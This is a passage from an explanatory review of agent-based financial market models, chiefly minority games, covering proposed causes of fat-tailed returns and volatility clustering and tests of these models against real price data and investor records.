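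Yeung and colleagues concede that the cycles' "rigid periodicities cannot be reproduced in real markets", and they suggest giving agents different memories and caps. Identical caps are an obvious source of the rigidity, since they make trendsetters reach their limits at almost the same time. Giardina and Bouchaud write that their oscillating market "does not look at all like real markets", where far more orders are matched.

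Both papers suggest that real markets would move away from such cycles. Easy profits from clear trends would tempt agents to trade more boldly, which would make prices more sensitive to orders until the trends broke up. This is plausible but untested, because both models keep the sensitivity fixed.

The realistic value of γ is also unclear. Yeung and colleagues cite evidence for about 0.5. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, found an average exponent of 0.489 across all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. But they measured how the price responds to one trader's large order, whereas γ describes the response to everyone's orders combined.

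Patzelt and Bouchaud (2017), in *Universal scaling and nonlinearity of aggregate price impact in financial markets*, measured the combined effect of trades on price within the trading day. The price change was proportional to the volume imbalance when the imbalance was small and levelled off when it was large. No single value of γ can reproduce this shape. When they counted orders instead of volume, they found that prices hardly moved if nearly all orders were on the same side. In the Wealth Game, by contrast, the price moves furthest when all the agents are buying or all are selling.

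## Why do these models produce large price swings?

Real prices jump far more often than they would if price changes followed a bell curve, and turbulent periods persist. Market modellers most often try to reproduce these two stylised facts.

Researchers describe the jumps, or fat tails, with a power law. The chance that a return r is larger than some size x falls as

P(|r| > x) ∝ x^(−β)

where a smaller tail exponent β means more extreme moves. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, give a typical value of 3 for American stocks, and Galla and colleagues give a range of 3 to 5. With an exponent of 3, a move of ten standard deviations is eight times rarer than one of five. Under a bell curve, it would be more than 10^16 times rarer.

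Successive returns are almost uncorrelated, but large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. Galla and colleagues report that the correlation between the sizes of two returns falls as a power of the time between them, with an exponent of 0.1 to 0.3. With an exponent of 0.2, the correlation after 100 days is still 40% of its value after one day.

News does not explain many of the largest price jumps, and according to *Instability and Information*, neither do single large orders. Modellers therefore look for causes in trading itself. Capping agents' holdings can cause large swings, but the swings come in regular cycles, unlike those in real markets.

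### Why the basic game has thin tails

In the basic minority game, every agent trades one unit in every round, so A is a sum of N choices of +1 or −1. If the choices are nearly independent, A follows a bell curve. When 1,001 agents choose by tossing coins, A has a standard deviation of about 32 and practically never reaches 320. In the crowded phase the choices are far from independent, but the distribution of returns is no more realistic. Galla and colleagues show that returns bunch around several separate values because the whole market oscillates.

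These models need changes in trading volume to produce large price swings. Suppose 100 agents trade in nine rounds out of ten and 10,000 trade in the tenth, each tossing a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. The number of buyers minus the number of sellers, A, then has a standard deviation of 10 in quiet rounds, 100 in busy ones and about 33 overall. Moves larger than five times the overall standard deviation happen in about one round in 100, compared with one in 1.7 million under a bell curve. If busy rounds also come in long runs, periods of high volatility cluster together.

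This works only if the liquidity λ stays constant. If λ grew with the square root of the volume, typical returns would be the same size in busy and quiet rounds, and the fat tails would vanish. Galla and colleagues acknowledge that liquidity may vary in real markets but leave this variation out of their models.

### Near the critical point

Volume changes by itself when speculators can stay out of the market. Physicists call this version the grand-canonical minority game, after physical systems that exchange particles with their surroundings. Challet and Marsili, in *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model*, analysed a simple form of it. Each speculator has one strategy and trades only while that strategy's score is high enough. The score changes in each round by

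−aA − κ

where a is the action the strategy prescribes and κ is the gain per round that would make trading worthwhile. (The paper writes ε for κ.) The market also includes producers.

Challet and Marsili solved this game for an infinitely large market. In such a market, returns follow a bell curve unless κ = 0 and there are enough speculators. With one producer per information state, the threshold is 4.15 speculators per state. Finite markets have fat tails near these critical settings. With κ = 0.01 and about 570 speculators facing 28 information states, the tail exponent was 2.8, close to the value in real markets. With about 1,800 speculators and 9 states, it was 1.4.

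The fat tails come from a feedback between volatility and participation. All scores depend on the same A, so a volatile spell makes them all fluctuate at once, and many speculators start or stop trading together. This makes A more volatile, which makes the scores fluctuate again. If the market has clear patterns, or if κ is large, the scores also drift steadily, and the drift outweighs these fluctuations. Near the critical point, hardly any pattern is left to cause a drift, so a volatile spell can sustain itself. Yeung and Zhang compare the rare occasions when many speculators enter at once to market crashes.

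Games with evolving capital behave similarly. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, the tails grew fatter as the information ratio α fell from 1.98 to 0.64, just above the critical value of about 0.6. At α = 0.64, the correlation between the sizes of returns decayed as a power of time, with an exponent that was also about 0.64. Further from the critical point, it decayed exponentially. The power law is the right shape, but the correlation decays too fast. Only about 5% of the one-round correlation remains after 100 rounds, compared with 40% for an exponent of 0.2. Volume alone can't explain the fat tails in this game. The return is A divided by volume, so scaling up every order by the same factor would leave it unchanged, and the distribution of capital must therefore matter too.

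The usual explanation for why a real market would be near a critical point is that patterns attract speculators, whose trading removes the patterns until what remains is barely worth exploiting. This is plausible, and it would bring a market close to the point where predictability vanishes. It does not explain why so many markets have a tail exponent near 3, even though the exponent in the model varies with the number of speculators. Challet and Marsili leave that question open.

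Market size is another difficulty. The region with fat tails narrows as N^(−1/4), so it is half as wide in a market with 16 times as many agents. For any fixed κ above zero, the fat tails disappear abruptly once the market is large enough, but large stock markets show no sign of this. One possible defence is that N should count distinct strategies, which may be few, instead of traders.

Even in the critical region, not every run has fat tails. Challet, Marsili and De Martino ran 50 simulations at each setting in *Stylized facts in minority games with memory*, and in some of them returns followed an ordinary bell curve. If real markets worked this way, some would have fat tails and others would not. The runs differ because agents never forget old scores, so the starting conditions keep their influence. When the modellers made old scores fade, this influence disappeared and returns at first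 followed a bell curve. Long after the initial scores had faded, violent swings set in, which the existing theory could not explain.

These large price swings also depend on speculators ignoring their own market impact. *Minority Games and stylized facts* reports that all the stylised facts disappear if enough speculators account for their impact, which large professional traders have good reason to do.

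A different kind of model also links efficiency to fragility. In *Information Efficiency and Financial Stability*, Caccioli and Marsili (2010) studied traders with private information about an asset's dividends, plus one group that knew only a public signal unrelated to the dividends. The uninformed group traded heavily only once the informed traders had brought prices close to the dividends. Near that point, tiny changes in the market's settings could greatly change traders' investments. The uninformed traders did not destabilise prices in this model, so the link to bubbles is a conjecture.

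### When efficiency itself causes jumps

Patzelt and Pawelzik (2012), in *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets*, argue that removing patterns is enough to cause large price jumps. They use the same kind of cash-and-share market as Patzelt's dissertation. Each agent has one fixed strategy, so the market adapts only as wealth moves between agents.

One study compared two kinds of public information in markets with 1,024 speculators and 512 information states. When the information came from outside at random, returns shrank to a narrow band and followed a bell curve. When the information was the price's last nine rises and falls, returns also shrank on average, but the largest ones shrank much less. The tail of the return distribution closely matched that of daily returns on the Dow Jones index since 1900, and volatility clustering lasted more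 than two years in both, counting each round as a day.

A price that has been alternating between rises and falls shows how this happens:

1. Only two nine-round histories keep coming up. Wealth moves to the strategies that trade against the price change after each of them.
2. The price changes shrink until purchases and sales almost balance.
3. Tiny imbalances now decide whether the price rises or falls. Eventually one of them breaks the alternation and produces a history that has not occurred for a long time.
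4. Wealth has adapted to the two recent histories, so orders after the unfamiliar one don't balance, and the price jumps.

The unexpected move then stays in the record for nine rounds, so more unfamiliar histories can follow.

In the simulations, returns were indeed larger the longer it had been since the current information state last occurred. To check this explanation, Patzelt and Pawelzik went back to supplying information from outside, but made some states much rarer than others. Large returns still followed the states that had been absent longest. This is good evidence that unfamiliar information causes the jumps in the model, whatever its source.

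The fat tails appeared over a wide range of settings and were heaviest where average returns had shrunk most. In this model they are a sign of efficiency, whereas the large swings in the crowded phase of the minority game occur because coordination breaks down. A close match with real data may still require some tuning. The best fit came from settings where speculators earned most, and according to the supplement to *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets*, their income peaks close to the critical point of two speculators per information state. Patzelt and Pawelzik suggest that real traders would choose such markets, an argument much like the one that patterns attract speculators.

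The model's main weakness is that its agents respond only to the last few price moves, while real traders also respond to company reports, interest rates and much else. The results still hold when agents use a mixture of price history and outside information, as long as price history dominates, but nobody knows whether it does in real markets.

*Bubbles, Jumps, and Scaling from Properly Anticipated Prices* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) uses a model without strategies or wealth. The price is the number of buyers divided by the number of sellers. Each speculator buys with a probability roughly equal to the share of buyers in the last round, so on average the price does not change and nobody can forecast its direction.

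The number of sellers drifts over its whole range because nothing pulls it back, and it spends about as much time at every value. When sellers are scarce, small changes in their number move the price a lot. If there are 5,000 buyers and 5,000 sellers, a typical change of 50 sellers moves the price by about 2%. If only 100 of the 10,000 agents are selling, a typical change is 10 sellers, but it moves the price by about 10%.

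When the number of sellers d is small, it typically changes by √d, so the return is about √d/d = 1/√d. A return larger than x therefore requires fewer than 1/x² sellers. Since all values of d are equally likely, the probability of such a return is proportional to x^(−2). The tail exponent is therefore 2, which means fatter tails than in real markets, though the exponent is higher in small markets or when more agents trade at random.

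Patzelt and Pawelzik also tested one prediction on people. In a game with 11 players, those who bet against the latest change in the group's choices tended to win. One choice had at least twice as many supporters as the other in more rounds than if players had tossed coins, but the effect was weaker than in the model. The experiment supports the claim that people can remove predictable reversals and create lopsided markets in the process, but it was much too short to measure a tail exponent.

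### Slow shifts of wealth between strategies

Markets can also become unstable when too much wealth is invested in the wrong strategies. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) treats strategies as species and the wealth invested in them as population sizes. Besides trend followers, its model includes value investors, who buy when the price is below their estimate of the stock's value and sell when it is above, and noise traders, who trade mostly at random with a slight pull towards the same estimate.

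Each strategy's return depends on how much wealth the others hold. Near the balance point, where all three strategies earn about 2% a year, each earns less as its own wealth grows and more as the wealth of either of the others grows. Wealth therefore moves towards this point on average. The market is calm there, but volatility rises sharply if trend followers hold too much of the wealth and value investors too little.

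Chance keeps pushing the market away from the balance point, because investors can't easily distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one. The usual measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average annual return divided by its standard deviation. Scholl and colleagues estimate that the time needed to detect an advantage is

τ = (s/ΔS)²

where ΔS is the difference in Sharpe ratio and s is the required number of standard deviations. Buying and holding the S&P index has a ratio of about 0.5. To show with two standard deviations of confidence that a strategy with a ratio of 0.6 is better would take (2/0.1)² = 400 years.

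In a 200-year simulation, the market entered the volatile region several times. The wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing, the gap between price and value. Volatility was highest when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were rich.

These figures come from fitting a formula to the same simulated history it describes, so they show how the model works rather than how well it would forecast. Scholl and colleagues don't report a tail exponent. Their explanation fits volatile periods that last for months or years better than sudden jumps, because wealth usually moves slowly between strategies.

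The study by Scholl and colleagues also doesn't separate the effect of wealth from that of debt. Value investors in the model can hold up to eight times their own wealth in stock, and their wealth sometimes falls abruptly. Scholl and colleagues observed more volatility clustering when investors borrowed more, but did not study this in detail.

### Borrowing and forced sales

Debt can force a trader to sell when they would rather buy. Leverage is the value of a trader's assets divided by the trader's own wealth. Suppose a fund with wealth of 10 borrows 40 and buys shares worth 50. Its leverage is 5, the most its bank allows. If the price falls by 4%, the shares are worth 48, the fund's wealth is 8 and its leverage is 6. To return to 5, it must sell shares worth 8, a sixth of what it holds, and use the money to repay part of the loan. A lender's demand to reduce the loan in this way is called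 a margin call.

Thurner and colleagues built a model market with noise traders and ten funds that buy when the price is below the asset's value. When the funds couldn't borrow, they bought as the price fell, which made the market slightly calmer, and the distribution of returns stayed close to a bell curve. When they could borrow, they still steadied the price until they reached their leverage limit. After that, a further fall forced them to sell, which pushed the price even lower and forced more sales.

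The tails grew fatter as the modellers raised the leverage limit. The tail exponent was about 3 at a limit of 7.5, and it levelled off at about 2.5 at a limit of 10. The largest falls all happened when at least one fund was at its limit. The noise traders' orders were not unusual during the crashes.

During calm periods, funds that borrow more earn more and attract more money from investors, so average leverage rises until a crash bankrupts the funds that borrowed the most. Banks can increase the risk of defaults by trying to be careful. When every bank in the model lowered its leverage limit after volatility rose, the funds all had to sell at the same time. This caused more defaults than a fixed limit did, at least for normal limits between 7 and 15.

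The model produces fat tails only for falling prices, while real prices also make sudden large gains. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) notes that this is because the funds never bet on a fall. If they could sell borrowed shares, a sharp rise might force them to buy the shares back, but the model can't test this. The result also depends on what funds in trouble do. Thurner and colleagues point out that the feedback would vanish if funds never sold into a falling market and the bank kept the shares it took over from failed funds.

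*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that leverage causes both large price jumps and volatility clustering. It models a market with an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, and varies both leverage and how strongly the asset's value anchors the price. With a weak anchor, the tail exponent fell from 6.5 without leverage to 3.3 at a leverage of 8 and 2.3 at 12. Volatility clustering hardly changed with leverage, but it roughly doubled when the anchor was weakened, even without borrowing. Leverage may therefore explain the size of the jumps but not why turbulent periods last.

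Funds can be forced to sell even if they have no debt. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) study arbitrageurs, specialists who bet that a mispriced asset will return to its true value. Arbitrageurs mostly use money from investors who don't understand the trades and so judge them by past returns. If a mispricing gets worse, the arbitrageurs lose money and their investors withdraw capital, even though the expected profit is now larger.

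In a numerical example, an asset is worth 1. Pessimistic traders would push its price down to 0.7, but arbitrageurs invest all their capital, 0.2, and keep the price at 0.9. The traders then become pessimistic enough to lower the price by another 0.1. If the arbitrageurs still had 0.2 to invest, the price would fall to 0.8. Instead, losses and withdrawals by their investors reduce their capital to 0.164, and the price falls to 0.764. The arbitrageurs now hold about 4% fewer shares than before, even though they know that the price will return to 1 in the next period.

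Arbitrageurs could protect themselves by keeping some money in reserve. In this example, they invest everything only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%. Outsiders with fresh capital could also step in, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that few have the necessary expertise and reputation. The model has only three periods, so it can't produce a tail exponent or volatility clustering. It explains why a correction may fail, but another mechanism must produce the repeated shocks.

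In the minority game, losses usually weaken the crowd. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, losses instead remove money from traders who trade against the crowd and would have been right if they had been able to wait.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these models can produce unusually large price moves, so fat tails alone aren't enough to tell which model is right. Their predictions differ on when large moves happen and which markets have more of them.

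| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point | Extreme moves come with bursts of participation and become rarer in larger markets | Number of active traders in markets of different sizes |
| Efficiency instability | Extreme moves follow conditions that traders have not seen for a long time | A record of the information traders act on |
| Market ecology | Volatility rises when trend followers gain wealth relative to value investors | Wealth invested in each strategy over many years |
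| Leverage | Extreme falls happen when funds are at their borrowing limits, and the tails change with those limits | Funds' debts and margin requirements |
| Withdrawals from arbitrageurs | Mispricings last longer after the specialists in that market have lost money | Flows into and out of specialist funds |

Measuring returns over different periods is another way to test the critical-point explanation. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, returns near the critical point had almost the same distribution over 1, 4, 16 and 64 rounds. Further away, the distribution approached a bell curve as the period grew longer. The time a real market's returns take to approach a bell curve could therefore indicate how far the market is from its critical point, although the paper did not work out the exact relationship.

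Changes in lending rules offer the most direct test of whether leverage causes large price swings. Thurner and colleagues predict that fat tails and volatility clustering should both increase when leverage rises and decrease when it falls. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* implies that only the tails should change. Either way, a tail exponent that stayed near 3 in markets with very different borrowing limits would be hard to explain by leverage alone.

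The critical point and the efficiency instability are easier to tell apart in a simulation than in a real market. Challet and Marsili drew their information states at random, each equally likely, and still found fat tails. In Patzelt and Pawelzik's model, the same kind of information usually removed the fat tails. Researchers cannot replace the information in a real market, but they could look for conditions that regularly precede large moves and check how recently traders had last encountered them.

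The explanations may also work together. For example, wealth might move slowly towards heavily indebted funds until an unfamiliar event forces them to sell. To trace this, researchers would need to know who traded with whom and how much each had borrowed. Scholl and colleagues note that most researchers can't get the trading data, though regulators may have access to the balance sheets of all market participants.

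## How well do the models fit real market data?

The comparisons so far have mostly tested whether a model's price changes resemble real ones. Three harder tests are whether a model fitted to past prices helps to forecast later ones, whether its agents behave like real traders, and whether it correctly predicts the effects of changing the rules of trading.

Minority-game models can pass the first test, but so can many rival models. Forecasts from minority-game models have been more accurate than chance, but have not been shown to be profitable after trading costs. Records of individual traders support some of the models' assumptions and contradict others. The evidence on rule changes is still mostly theoretical.

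### Why so many models match the same statistics

A tail exponent is a single number, and most models have several settings that change it. Funds that borrow up to a limit can produce an exponent of about 3, and so can speculators near the critical point of a minority game. Both results depend on the settings the modellers choose, so matching the exponent seen in market data gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

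Power laws can also arise in many other ways. Morton de Lachapelle and Challet (2009), in *Turnover, account value and diversification of real traders*, mention random growth with a lower limit, unequal wealth among traders, and the way traders place and cancel limit orders. They compare agent-based modelling to reverse engineering and write that when a model reproduces the stylised facts, "one never knows if this is achieved for good reasons", although they make an exception for volatility clustering.

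De Martino and Marsili argue that a large crowd's collective behaviour may have purely statistical features that even a very simplified model can capture. They see the main contribution of statistical physics as separating these general features from those specific to a particular system. But if a statistic hardly depends on how individual agents behave, we can't learn much from it about how real traders behave.

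In 2006, the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod criticised econophysics, the study of economies with the methods of physics, in *Worrying Trends in Econophysics*. They credited the field with useful work in finance, where data are plentiful. But they complained that econophysicists overlooked earlier research by economists, resisted rigorous statistical methods and expected to find universal laws. They were most concerned about models in which people exchange a fixed total of money, much as colliding particles exchange energy. Real economies also produce things, so total income isn't fixed.

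The physicist Joseph McCauley replied that he had long made many of the same criticisms, but he disagreed with others and with part of the proposed remedy. He considered standard economic theory a poor guide because it fits market data badly.

The objection to fixed totals matters less for short-term trading, where cash and shares mostly just change hands, than over decades, as companies grow and investors add savings. The complaint about statistical methods applies more directly to the models in this field, especially to claims that they can forecast prices.

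### Twenty years of the Hang Seng Index

Yeung and colleagues tested the Wealth Game on Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index over 5,045 trading days, from January 1987 to May 2007. The agents traded a fictitious stock whose price equalled the index, and their orders did not affect the price. The trial compared four ways of scoring strategies, with 10,000 agents for each.

In the more realistic of two versions, agents started with enough cash to buy five units of the index. Wealth limited each agent's position, so an agent that could afford three units could hold or owe at most three. An agent whose wealth fell below the price of one unit could no longer open a position, and its wealth never changed again.

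The table gives final wealth as a multiple of the index's closing value on the last day.

| Scoring rule | Average wealth | Best agent | Agents that beat the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Game | 1.85 | 11.16 | 10.4% |
| Minority game | 1.47 | 17.15 | 8.68% |
| $-game | 1.40 | 11.13 | 6.40% |
| Majority game | 1.31 | 10.88 | 5.45% |

The Wealth Game had the highest average wealth, but it was only 37% of what a passive investor would have had. An agent that spent all its cash on the index at the start and never traded again would have ended with five units, and so with a wealth of 5. The index rose about eightfold over the period, and so would this agent's money, while the average agent's money roughly tripled. These figures leave out dividends, interest and trading costs, and trading costs would have reduced the active agents' wealth more.

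Yeung and colleagues instead compared the agents with others that made random decisions, and only 0.03% of the random agents beat the index. Random traders are easy to beat in a rising market because they owe stock about as often as they own it, so they gain little from the rise. Some of the Wealth Game agents' advantage may therefore come from owning the index more of the time rather than from skill in timing.

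The trial also excluded buying and holding, the most successful simple strategy, because every strategy had to include at least one decision to buy and one to sell. The rule was meant to stop agents getting stuck on the wrong side of a long trend, and no agent went bankrupt while it applied. When Yeung and colleagues dropped it, 0.7% of agents went bankrupt in the Wealth Game and 4.7% in the minority game.

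The other version had a fixed cap of three units, and agents started with no wealth. The Wealth Game's average was 0.6, and the other three averages were between −0.12 and 0.08. Buying three units on credit at the start and holding them would have earned about 2.6.

The ranking of the scoring rules depended on the period. From April 2003 to May 2007, when the index rose fairly steadily, the Wealth Game had the best average and the minority game the worst. From July 1996 to March 2001, when the index rose and fell twice, the minority game did much better than the others and the Wealth Game did worst.

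This reversal fits the way the two games score strategies. The Wealth Game favours strategies that stay with a trend, while the minority game favours those that do well when prices soon reverse. The Wealth Game's better average over the whole 20 years is therefore partly due to the long rise in Hong Kong share prices.

Success in one period could also lead to losses in the next. The three richest agents in the Wealth Game had built up large holdings during the boom before 1997 and lost heavily in the crash. Typical agents lost less because they had never been rich enough to hold as much.

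### Forecasting with fitted games

The models can be tested more directly by feeding a real price history to the agents and treating their combined decision as a forecast. Johnson, Lamper and colleagues did this in *Application of multi-agent games to the prediction of financial time-series*, using hourly dollar-yen exchange rates from 1990 to 1999. The game correctly predicted the direction of about 54% of the moves. When the input was a random walk, its success rate fell to 50%, the rate expected from chance.

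Johnson and colleagues traded on every forecast and closed each position after an hour. This produced a steady profit on paper, but they acknowledge that transaction costs would be "prohibitive". If correct and incorrect forecasts involve moves of the same size, a success rate of 54% earns an average of 8% of the move per trade. With an average hourly move of 0.1%, a trade of $100,000 would earn $8, out of which the trader would have to pay the transaction costs of both buying and selling.

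Jefferies and colleagues describe the same test in more detail. The most successful strategy in the hourly data was to bet that the last move would reverse. Over longer intervals, no strategy remained the most successful for long. They also report that pooling the agents' predictions earned much more than splitting the money equally among agents who traded independently, which they attribute to "collective intelligence".

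In *Grand canonical minority game as a sign predictor*, Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2013) divided a fixed pool of strategies among different numbers of agents and tested the forecasts on an artificial series with known patterns. Forecasts improved as the number of agents fell, and a single agent that owned every strategy forecast best. When there are many agents, those without a good strategy can outvote those that have one.

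They also found that minority and majority scoring forecast equally well when prices come from outside the model. Majority scoring rewards strategies that predict the next move correctly, so the forecaster follows the majority of agents. Minority scoring rewards strategies that predict it incorrectly, but the forecaster then goes against the majority, so both methods use the same pattern. A successful forecast is therefore not evidence that real traders are playing a minority game.

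On futures contracts for the Warsaw stock index, the single agent correctly predicted about 70% of moves within the day. A standard linear filter, which predicts each move from the one before, was right 68% of the time. The best strategy was again to bet on a reversal. The patterns were weaker in London, where the success rate for the drug company AstraZeneca was 60%.

Even 70% accuracy wasn't enough to make money. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki point out that a trader who acts on the forecast becomes part of the next price move, so the forecast may describe only the trader's own transaction. To profit, the trader would have to predict at least two moves ahead. Some of the reversals may also come from trades alternating between a dealer's buying and selling prices, and a trader could not profit from those.

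Andersen and Sornette, in *A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems*, looked for rare moments when the agents' decisions are already fixed two rounds ahead. Suppose agents remember three moves, and the last three were down, up, down. After the next move, the history will be "up, down, up" or "up, down, down". A strategy that prescribes buying after both will buy in the round after next, whichever way the next move goes. If enough agents are using strategies whose choice doesn't depend on the next move, and most of them agree, the direction of the later move is certain.

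In a simulated minority game with 101 agents, 17.5% of rounds were predictable in this way. Almost none would have been if the agents had used random strategies at random times, so their actions must have become synchronized.

To test the idea on real prices, Andersen and Sornette fitted ten $-games to 61 days of the Nasdaq Composite index and used them to forecast the next 62. The forecasts were correct on 53% of those days. Accuracy was higher when the fixed decisions were more one-sided, at 67% on the 39 days that passed a moderate threshold and 82% on the 17 that passed a stricter one.

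Coin tosses would get at least 14 out of 17 right about 0.6% of the time. But Andersen and Sornette report results for ten thresholds, and the 82% stands out only because it is the highest rate based on more than a few days. At the next threshold up, the rate was 70% on ten days. The result is promising, but 62 days are far too few for a firm conclusion.

Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover (2012) ran a larger test, with 606 forecasts of the Nasdaq, in *Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games Using Genetic Algorithms*. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, to search for games that reproduced the recent price history, then used the best games to forecast the next day's direction. Five types of game were correct 54% to 57% of the time on average, and at most 2% of 1,000 coin-tossing forecasters did better.

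The games did best in two periods with a strong trend, one upward and one downward, which together made up a third of the days. In those periods, games with a majority payoff were correct about two-thirds of the time. But Wiesinger and colleagues define a trend as a period with at least twice as many moves in one direction as in the other, so a forecaster who always predicted the direction of the trend would also have been correct at least two-thirds of the time. The games had to detect the trend from earlier prices, but a much simpler rule might also have detected it.

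In the four periods without a trend, the success rate was only 51% to 53%, and none of the five results was clearly better than chance. One trending period and one trendless period overlap by nearly two months in 1984, so the sample is slightly smaller than it looks. Wiesinger and colleagues don't deduct trading costs.

*Predictability of Shanghai Stock Market by Agent-based Mix-game Model*, by Gou, also supports mixing the two payoffs. It reports that a mixed game forecast Shanghai share prices at least 3% more accurately than a minority game, though the accuracy depended on which strategies the agents received at the start. In the Nasdaq test, by contrast, the mixed game did no better than the pure majority game.

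### What prices can reveal about the agents

Fitting a game to prices might still be useful if it revealed what kinds of traders were in the market. *Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population* provides some evidence that this can work in principle. The researchers generated prices with one game, then ran other games on the same prices to try to identify its settings. The best match was the game with the same settings as the original.

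In that test, the right answer was always among the candidates. A real market isn't a minority game with unknown settings, so even the best-fitting game may describe it poorly. Many games can also fit equally well. With a memory of three rounds and two strategies per agent, each agent's tables have 16 entries, so two agents have 32 and 50 agents have 800. Wiesinger and colleagues use a period of 25 daily price moves as an example, and the directions of those moves provide only 25 yes-or-no facts. The sizes of the moves add information, but not nearly enough to determine every table.

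Wiesinger and colleagues partly allow for this by repeating the search ten times and measuring uncertainty from the differences between the solutions. The fitted games can most reliably be used to identify a general tendency, such as whether trend following fits a period better than betting on reversals. Even this needs care, because the minority games also did better than chance in the study's trending periods.

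Newer calibration methods deal with uncertainty more systematically. In simulation-based inference, researchers run a model thousands of times with different settings and train a neural network on the results. Given a real price history, the network then estimates a range of plausible values for each setting. A wide range means that the data barely constrain that setting. But the estimates are calculated as if the model were correct, so a narrow range doesn't show that real traders resemble the model's agents.

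Some parameters are easier to estimate because they affect different statistics. In the order-book model of *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, for example, one could estimate how strongly value anchors the price from volatility clustering, and then leverage from the size of price jumps. Prices alone couldn't rule out a different model that produces the same effects, which is why data on the traders are valuable.

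### Do real traders behave like the agents?

Investor records support one central assumption, that many traders bet against recent price moves. *Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) describes how researchers study individual investors using surveys, brokers' files and market-wide records. *How Covid mobility restrictions modified the population of investors* (2022) cites several papers showing that households tend to be contrarian.

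Investors can become more or less contrarian over time. The Italian households in *How Covid mobility restrictions modified the population of investors* were contrarian throughout the period studied, but less so during and after the lockdown, when they bought less, or sold more, than their earlier behaviour would have predicted. Most minority-game models instead fix each agent's payoff rule for the whole game.

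Access to credit also seems to affect how people trade. *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect* (2026), a study of several countries during the pandemic, found that people trading with their own cash were more contrarian than those trading with borrowed money. The cash traders also showed more signs of the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

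The records show contrarian trading, but they do not establish that traders hold the expectations behind the minority payoff. Some investors sell after a rise because it feels good to lock in a profit (the disposition effect), and they look the same in the data as investors who expect the price to fall. Limit orders can also make traders look contrarian, whatever they expect. And contrarian households need others to sell to them when prices fall, so the market as a whole could still reward following the trend.

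Data on trade size bear more directly on finite capital. Morton de Lachapelle and Challet studied 19 million orders placed by 120,000 clients of the Swiss online broker Swissquote between 2003 and 2009. They left out orders in markets where clients could trade with more than their own money, and compared each client's average trade size with the value of their account. Trade size grew as a power of account value, with an exponent of 0.84 for individuals with smaller accounts and 0.54 for those with larger ones. The table compares these results with the rules in two of the models.

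| Model or data | Size of a trade when wealth is ten times as large |
|---|---|
| Wealth Game with a fixed cap | the same |
| Minority game with evolving capital | 10 times as large |
| Swissquote individuals, larger accounts | 3.5 times as large |
| Swissquote individuals, smaller accounts | 6.9 times as large |

Real traders fall between the two models. If wealthy speculators trade a smaller fraction of their capital, they move the price less than the models with evolving capital assume. Success would then increase a strategy's influence more slowly, and the survivors would need more capital to remove the same pattern. But the models describe how a given trader's orders change after a gain or a loss, and the data don't show this because they compare richer traders with poorer ones.

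Morton de Lachapelle and Challet explain the pattern by transaction costs, which make it sensible to own only a few stocks when an account is small and to spread the money over more of them as it grows. The models have only one asset, so their agents can't diversify. Clients with equally valuable accounts also often differed by a factor of two in the size of their trades.

Investors in the data traded a much larger fraction of their capital at a time than agents in most simulations with evolving capital, who invest 10% or less. About 45% of individual clients traded more than a fifth of their account in an average transaction, compared with less than 10% of professional asset managers. But real investors trade far less often than once per round, so the real and simulated fractions aren't strictly comparable.

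The minority game also predicts that adapting to the market can be worse than acting at random. Zhou, Mu and colleagues (2011) examined this in *Strategies used as spectroscopy of financial markets reveal new stylized facts*, using records of 2.3 million investors in 32 mainland Chinese stocks on the Shenzhen exchange in 2003. They moved each investor's trades to random times, keeping the number and size of the trades the same, and repeated this 2,000 times per investor. They did the same for investors in the exchange's separate market for shares priced in Hong Kong dollars.

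On average, random timing earned more than the investors' real timing, for both individuals and institutions and in both markets. This result accounts for trading costs. Trading too often doesn't explain it by itself, because the random versions had the same number and size of trades. The result resembles the crowded phase of the minority game, where agents who follow their best strategies lose more than agents who choose at random.

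The comparison has the same flaw as the virtual scores in the minority game, since it assumes that the random trades would have left prices unchanged. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results would probably be quite different if most investors traded at random. The study supports the prediction that traders can do worse by trying to time the market, but it doesn't show that crowding is the reason, because bad timing has other possible causes, such as the disposition effect.

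### Predicting the effect of a transaction tax

Predicting the effect of a new rule is a harder test than fitting old data, because modellers can't adjust the settings to match a result they haven't seen. Giardina and Bouchaud used their model of bubbles and crashes to study a tax on every transaction, often associated with the economist James Tobin. Agents in the model deduct the tax from a strategy's score whenever the strategy would have traded.

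When orders move the price only slightly, a tax can stop the model's regular bubbles. If the tax is larger than what the first few price rises earn beyond the interest on cash, buying no longer looks worthwhile and the bubble never begins. With a somewhat lower tax, only some of the bubbles form.

Giardina and Bouchaud think real markets are in a different regime, where orders move the price more strongly. A tax on trades would then have to be a few per cent to have a real effect. A tax of about 0.01% would probably change little and would just add to what traders already pay in fees, spreads and market impact.

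One possible test is the 0.2% tax that France introduced in 2012 on purchases of shares in large French companies. The model implies that the tax should have had little effect on volatility. Finding little effect would be weak evidence for the model, since many others would predict the same. A better test would be a rule change for which the models make different predictions, such as a new limit on borrowing. The minority game in its usual form makes no prediction about such a limit, because its agents never borrow.

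## What do the models say about road traffic?

These models are easier to test on road traffic than on markets, where data rarely show what a trader was trying to achieve or what would have happened under different rules. Most drivers want a short trip, and a road operator or navigation company can change the conditions and measure the result.

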